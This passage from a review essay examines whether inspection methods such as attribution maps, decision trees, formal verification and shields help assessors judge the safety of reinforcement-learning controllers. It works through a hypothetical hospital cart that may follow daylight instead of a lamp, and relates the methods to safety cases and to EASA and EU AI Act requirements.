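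Attribution maps have added little in other prediction and comparison tasks. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps of important objects were no better than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man controller would do. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 people short clips of three Pac-Man controllers, with or without maps. One controller had the normal reward, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each controller, described its strategy, and chose which of two controllers they would want to play for them.

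People were better at selecting the important objects when HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the clips than when the clips were random. Among people who saw no maps, the selected clips also made it easier to choose the better controller. Adding maps made no significant difference to any of the tasks, although descriptions of strategy seemed slightly better when people saw maps with the selected clips. Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. Seeing what a controller is sensitive to does not help people who cannot tell what a good controller would be sensitive to. One participant, for example, did not know whether to prefer an AI that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area.

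Huber, Weitz and André (2021) also describe two earlier experiments by Amir and Amir, with 40 and 48 participants, in which clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose the better of two Pac-Man controllers. The evidence that selected clips help people choose the better controller is therefore fairly consistent, although the better of two controllers for a hospital cart may still be unsafe.

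Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to work out what an MsPacman decision tree would do in four situations and to rate their trust in it. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the study is weak support for this. Every participant had the tree, so we can't tell how much it helped them. The questions also list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree tests feature 13 first, so participants may have been reading a different tree.

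### How close these tasks come to an assessment

Researchers often ask people to predict a controller's next action, partly because the answers are easy to score. Gyevnar and Towers warn that people may be able to guess the answer, and that one action reveals little about a controller that takes thousands. People can also predict correctly from a false belief. In the training ward, someone who believes that the hospital cart follows the lamp will predict every turn correctly, even if the cart actually follows daylight.

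Naming a goal is closer to an assessor's work, because the answer applies to many situations. But Towers and colleagues had people choose from four goals that always included the right one. An assessor has no such list and may never think of daylight. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people to rank the parts of a controller's reward by priority. This shows whether they understand the controller's trade-offs, but the cart's reward has no part for daylight, so daylight could not appear in the ranking.

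Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking what would have to change in a scene for the controller to act differently. This would suit the cart well. If a person answers "light another lamp", the assessor can test that answer to find out whether the person has understood the cart. The coffee study is similar, except that it started from a known failure. Before deployment, the assessor has to find both the situation in which the controller fails and the cause.

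Siu and colleagues' task is the closest to the final decision, since participants had to judge whether a system was acceptable in every permitted case. But they judged written rules in a small game, not a trained network with a camera. None of these studies asked people whether to deploy a finished controller that might have a hidden fault. A hospital could run such a test with several carts, some trained to follow the lamp and others to follow daylight. One group of assessors would have a simulator, and the other would have the same simulator plus the disclosures. Comparing how many unsafe carts each group approved would show whether the disclosures helped, and comparing how many safe carts each group rejected would show whether the disclosures had only made assessors more cautious.

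### Untrained people with little time

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that poor results in these studies do not show that an expert would fail, because the participants were mostly members of the public or students, while a real assessor would have training and far more time. Half of the people in Towers and colleagues' study finished within about 14 minutes, including the instructions and all 16 goal questions. Participants in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) took about 10 minutes on average. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that the explanations or the task confused some people, and that they did not check whether participants kept paying attention.

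There is some evidence that more time alone would not be enough. In Towers and colleagues' study, people who spent longer were only slightly more accurate. Anderson and colleagues held two-hour sessions in which participants had a 20-minute tutorial and up to eight minutes for most decisions, but the participants' predictions did not improve.

The evidence on training is mixed. In Siu and colleagues' study, people who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Participants were right 65% of the time on average, which was higher than in the earlier study. But neither version made a significant difference compared with no active learning, so the higher average cannot be attributed to the teaching.

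Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a method from mathematics lessons. Participants watched a robot take its best route through small grids, then predicted its route through new ones. One group only made predictions, another also explained them, and a third had to find and explain the mistake in a wrong route before predicting. Finding mistakes is closer to an assessor's work than watching correct behaviour is.

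The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The methods made no significant difference to people's predictions, either immediately or a day later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test, while the other group got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that the exercises help people remember, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Only 39 people took part and 30 returned for the second test, leaving 8 to 12 in each group. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 per group to detect an effect of the size found in similar work.

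Participants in these studies learned about a logic or a robot but were not trained to look for faults. Siu and colleagues note that experts in formal methods usually write rules and may have little practice at finding ways they fail, and suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance might help more. Incentives may also matter. Participants in the Siu study earned 67 cents for each correct answer and lost nothing for approving a bad rule set, whereas an assessor who approves an unsafe cart may be responsible for an injury.

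The reply is therefore a fair warning against applying these scores directly to professional assessors. But it gives no evidence that professionals do better, and the experts were confident when they were wrong, which is a reason to test professionals too.

Assessors could also change the task to counter the bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues suggest asking which of several rule sets is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, and showing example plans beside the rules. For the cart, a program could search for a permitted route that passes too close to a patient and show it to the assessor, who could then judge a specific failure instead of having to imagine every route the rules allow.

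## Using inspection as evidence in a safety case

An assessor who has judged a controller safe still has to convince other people, such as the hospital's managers or a regulator. Many standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The value of inspecting a controller depends partly on which steps of that argument the inspection can support.

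### How a claim rests on evidence

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the parts of a safety case using Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing one as a diagram. The developers start with a broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They also write down the assumptions and context on which each claim depends. One branch of a safety case for the hospital cart might look like this:

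| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The cart does not injure anyone on the ward |
| Strategy | Argue separately about each known hazard |
| Smaller claim | The cart never exceeds walking pace within two metres of a person |
| Evidence | Test results, or a proof about the controller |
| Assumption | The sensors detect everyone within two metres |
| Context | This ward, with dry floors and its present layout |

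The argument holds only while its assumptions are true and its context stays the same. If the hospital moves the cart to another ward, someone has to check both again, even though the cart hasn't changed.

Paterson and colleagues also present AMLAS, a six-stage process from the University of York for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. They designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, such as a road-sign detector. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers trained by reward and calls the result AMLAS-RL.

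### A vehicle that passed its general tests

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in eight unsafe zones, which could damage its cargo. Its controller receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of two wheels. The stages are:

1. **Scope.** The team studies the vehicle's surroundings, looks for hazards and sets three requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
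2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into terms the engineers can use. Here they need no translation, because the network has complete control of the vehicle.
3. **Data.** The developers plan the training and their own tests. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see.
4. **Learning.** The developers choose a reward, train the controller and run 1,000 trials.
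5. **Verification.** The separate team carries out its plan.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the controller inside the complete system and records the sequence of events before any fault.

The verification team ran 500 trials with random layouts and 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. The model records the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and how often each situation leads to another. A program called PRISM then calculated the chances of success and collision.

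| Measure | Requirement | Random layouts | Start near obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to stage 3 instead of deploying the vehicle.

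The general result of 60.8% does not establish the required 60% success rate, because with 500 trials it is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 56% to 65%. The drop to 57.6% near the obstacle could also be due to chance. The requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on every mission, but the tests report an average. If a quarter of the missions spent 62 steps in the zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.5 and the vehicle would appear to pass.

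In the developers' own tests, successful missions used an average of 89 of the 250 units of energy, but about 32% of missions ended with neither a success nor a collision, presumably because the energy ran out. Because the vehicle usually either arrives quickly or doesn't arrive at all, it may be getting stuck somewhere, but the published results do not show where or why.

None of the six stages requires anyone to examine the controller's internals. Imrie and colleagues list opacity among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems, but they assess the network by its behaviour. They come closest to inspection when they suggest that the simplified model might reveal a tendency, such as staying close to objects on certain routes. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model*, part of York's wider guidance, accepts static analysis of a learned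 model as an alternative to testing it, but notes that a lack of explainability can make this analysis hard.

### Where inspection could enter

Inspection could contribute to a process like AMLAS-RL in at least four ways: finding hazards, choosing tests, supporting a claim and investigating a failure. These uses place very different requirements on what the inspection reveals.

Finding hazards and choosing tests require the least accuracy from an inspection technique. Imrie and colleagues' verification team didn't need to look inside the network to think of starting the vehicle near the obstacle. For the hospital cart, a decision tree copied from the network might show that the network responds to the brightness of the window, so the assessor would know to vary the daylight and the lamp separately. If the tree is wrong, the assessor wastes a few trials. The risk is that the assessor skips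 those trials because the inspection showed no response to daylight.

Supporting a claim demands much more. Suppose the safety case claims that the cart chooses a bed by its lamp, and the evidence is a sentence the cart writes before it turns. The case then needs a second claim, that the sentence determines where the cart goes, backed by editing tests like those described earlier. Each disclosure has a weak point of this kind:

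| Disclosure | Most useful for | What the assessor must also check |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or program that runs the cart | Supporting a claim | Its inputs are correct |
| Tree copied from a network | Choosing tests | The network has the same fault |
| Named concepts | Finding hazards | The detectors respond to the right things |
| Reward forecasts | Finding hazards | The forecasts match what happens |
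| Attribution maps | Choosing tests | Changing the marked object changes the action |
| Selected clips | Choosing tests | They include dangers the cart does not recognise |
| Probes and sparse features | Investigating a failure | Changing the activations has the predicted effect |
| Stated reasons | Investigating a failure | Changing the words changes the action |

Inspection can reveal differences between networks that test scores don't show. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) compared two networks that advise clinicians and were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. One gave almost no weight to a patient's age, gender or ethnicity, while the other gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues say a regulator should know this before choosing between the networks. But they also warn against concluding that the first is less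 biased, because ignoring such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. The developers still have to give the regulator evidence on whether the networks are biased.

McDermid and colleagues add that accident investigators need global explanations as well as local ones. For the delivery vehicle, an investigator could start with the missions in which it ran out of energy and look for when it stopped making progress. Reward forecasts might show whether the controller still predicted that the vehicle would reach the goal, and probes might show whether the controller still encoded the goal's location.

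*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* applies similar ideas to an imagined trial in which a learned agent recommends turns and altitude changes to a human air traffic controller. In one proposed argument, the developers would split the agent's reward into keeping aircraft apart, following planned routes and avoiding excessive instructions, then examine whether the agent puts separation ahead of efficiency. The paper also warns that if the reward gives too little weight to a rare danger, the agent will be consistently wrong in a way that explanations alone may not reveal.

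### Proving a property without understanding the network

An assessor may not need to understand a controller if a computer can prove that it is safe. The proofs described earlier were mostly about trees and programs, but verifiers can also work directly on neural networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* defines the basic problem using a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network violates the safety property if some x in X gives an output f(x) in Y.

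Some verifiers search for such an input, as Z3 did with the trees. Others compute a range that contains every possible output, much as König and colleagues enclosed every possible state in a box. If no part of the range is unsafe, the property holds for every input in X.

Suppose a tiny network in the cart scores two actions from the distance d to the nearest person, in metres:

h = max(0, 3 − d)

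brake = 2 × h

carry on = 0.8 + 0.5 × h

The property is that the cart always brakes when d is between 0 and 2. The verifier works out the possible range of each quantity in turn:

| Distance | h | Brake | Carry on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 1.3 to 2.3 | Undecided |
| 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 1.8 to 2.3 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 1.3 to 1.8 | Proved |

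In the first row, the ranges for the two actions overlap, so the verifier can't rule out that "carry on" sometimes wins. In fact "carry on" never wins, because both scores rise and fall with the same h, but the ranges don't capture that relationship. When the verifier splits the distances in two, "brake" wins throughout each half. This proves the property for every distance up to two metres, including those never tested, without requiring anyone to know what h represents.

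Larger networks need many more splits, in the worst case exponentially many. The survey's benchmarks use small, fully connected networks for tasks such as cart-pole, moon landing and avoiding collisions between aircraft. Transformers, the type of network behind most vision-language-action models, remain an open problem because they contain operations that the usual methods handle poorly.

The example also covers only one decision. A proof about a whole journey would, like the earlier proofs about trees, need an accurate model of how the cart and the people around it move, and a hospital is unlikely to have one.

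Some newer methods map the inputs for which the network's output is unsafe, instead of giving a single verdict. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. The probabilistic method RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Assessors could use such a map to decide where to test, and developers could use it to decide where to retrain. But exact maps of larger networks can break into so many pieces that they exhaust memory and are hard to interpret.

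### Knowing which property to prove

Defenders of inspection can reply that someone has to know which properties to verify. A verifier could prove that the cart always brakes for people even if the cart carries every meal towards the daylight. To catch this fault, the assessor would have to specify that window brightness must not affect the choice of bed, and few people would think of that without a reason to suspect it. Similarly, the best steel-rolling program passed all its proofs and still got stuck, because nobody had required it to make progress.

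Properties are also easy to state wrongly. In Imrie and colleagues' simplified model, state 2 means a collision and state 3 means that the vehicle has reached the goal. Their printed formulas swap the two, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and success in at most 10%. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the reported results fit the intended requirements. The verification survey contains a similar slip in its example of a robot facing an obstacle. It puts the safe outcome where its definition calls for the unsafe one, so a verifier would report a violation when the robot correctly turned away.

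Inspection is less useful for familiar hazards. The assessor already knows that the cart must not hit people, and a proof that the controller meets this requirement is stronger evidence than any explanation. Inspection is more useful for unintended goals, because it can reveal a property that the assessor would not have thought to check.

Even then, the property may be hard to write for a controller with a camera, because "every picture of a ward with a lit lamp" can't be written as a simple range like a distance between 0 and 2 metres. The set X is usually a small region around one known input, such as one camera image with slight changes in brightness. A proof for that image would provide little evidence about a ward with different windows. An assessor would therefore probably still rely on trials for the choice of bed.

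### Shields and how to explain them

Another option is to let the network propose actions and have a separate program, called a shield, block the ones that are too risky. The claim that the cart avoids collisions then depends mainly on the shield. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a shield if their vehicle shows faults during deployment testing.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The risk of taking action a in state s is:

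risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × risk(s′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′. The term risk(s′) is the chance of breaking the rule within a chosen number of steps from s′ if the machine always takes the safest available action. The shield blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold the user sets.

Suppose the cart's risk threshold is 1%, and there is a 20% chance that a nurse will step out from behind a door. If she does, the cart will hit her 10% of the time at full speed, even if it brakes at once, and 2% of the time at low speed. The shield blocks the cart from continuing at full speed, because the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, but allows it to slow down first, because that risk is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%.

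A shield is normally a huge table of states and permitted actions, which is almost as hard to understand as a network. Rieder and colleagues make it readable by sorting the states into four categories:

- In a safe state, the risk of every action is within the threshold.
- In a critical state, some actions are within it and others are not.
- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds it, so the shield allows only the least risky one.
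- In an unsafe state, the machine has already broken the rule.

A first decision tree shows which category a state belongs to and why. A second shows which actions the shield permits in that state, and a third diagram shows what could happen if a blocked action were taken. In one example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classes this state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that the shield permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third diagram shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres away after one step and will then collide within two more steps even if it brakes.

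The largest shield tested, for a three-lane highway, had 232,216 entries. A single tree for it needed 555 nodes. When the explanation was split into two trees, the first had 57 nodes and the second an average of 45. Splitting brought little benefit in the simplest highway task, where a single tree needed seven nodes. The first tree classifies every state in the model exactly as the shield's calculation does, which avoids the fidelity problem of trees copied from networks.

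Rieder and colleagues use the size of the trees to measure how easy they are to understand, and leave a study with people for future work. That study is needed because people often wrongly approved formal rules in the experiments described earlier.

The trees also explain the shield, not the controller. A cart that follows daylight could take a meal to the wrong patient without the shield intervening, because no collision was likely. The assessor could still learn something about the controller from a record of blocked actions. If the shield keeps stopping the network from passing nurses at full speed, the network has not learned to avoid them, and the safety case depends almost entirely on the shield.

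The safety case then needs evidence that the shield's model is right. If the real chance of a nurse stepping out is 60% rather than 20%, the risk of slowing down is 1.2%, above the threshold, but the shield will still allow the cart to slow down. Like a deployed tree, the shield also needs correct inputs, which in a cart with a camera would come from another network. According to the verification survey, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small tasks with a limited number of distinct states.

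### What regulators ask for

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on explaining learned systems. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published it in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates what pilots and air traffic controllers need during operation from what developers, certifiers and investigators need before and afterwards. The second group needs much more detail about the system's inner workings, partly to find errors and the model's limits.

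For that group, the paper asks the applicant to do the following:

- identify and document methods that meet the stated needs for explanation
- give an indication of confidence in the system's outputs
- monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within specified limits
- record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after an incident

The paper mentions attribution maps and pictures of what a network's filters respond to as possible methods, but describes them as illustrative and likely to change with research. It does not set a standard for how faithful a map must be. An applicant could therefore submit a map that highlights the right objects, and the certifier would still have to ask whether the system depends on them.

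Issue 02 is also limited to systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data and stay fixed after approval. That would include a controller trained only to imitate labelled demonstrations, but not one trained by reward, as in reinforcement learning. A proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. EASA published the proposal on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August.

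EASA is also writing rules and published draft detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. The terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 02. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what an authority can review directly instead of relying on an independent assessment. The second question matters for inspection because an authority cannot probe a network or change its activations without access to it.

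The draft specifications respond to the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities, limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

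These duties are mainly for the benefit of the organisation using the system, which for the cart is the hospital. Article 13 does not prescribe a technique or require anyone to understand the network's internal workings. But a developer who discovers that a cart follows daylight would have a limitation to disclose in the instructions, and might not discover it without inspecting the controller.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by existing EU safety laws. If the cart falls into the second group, its developer has until the later date to comply.
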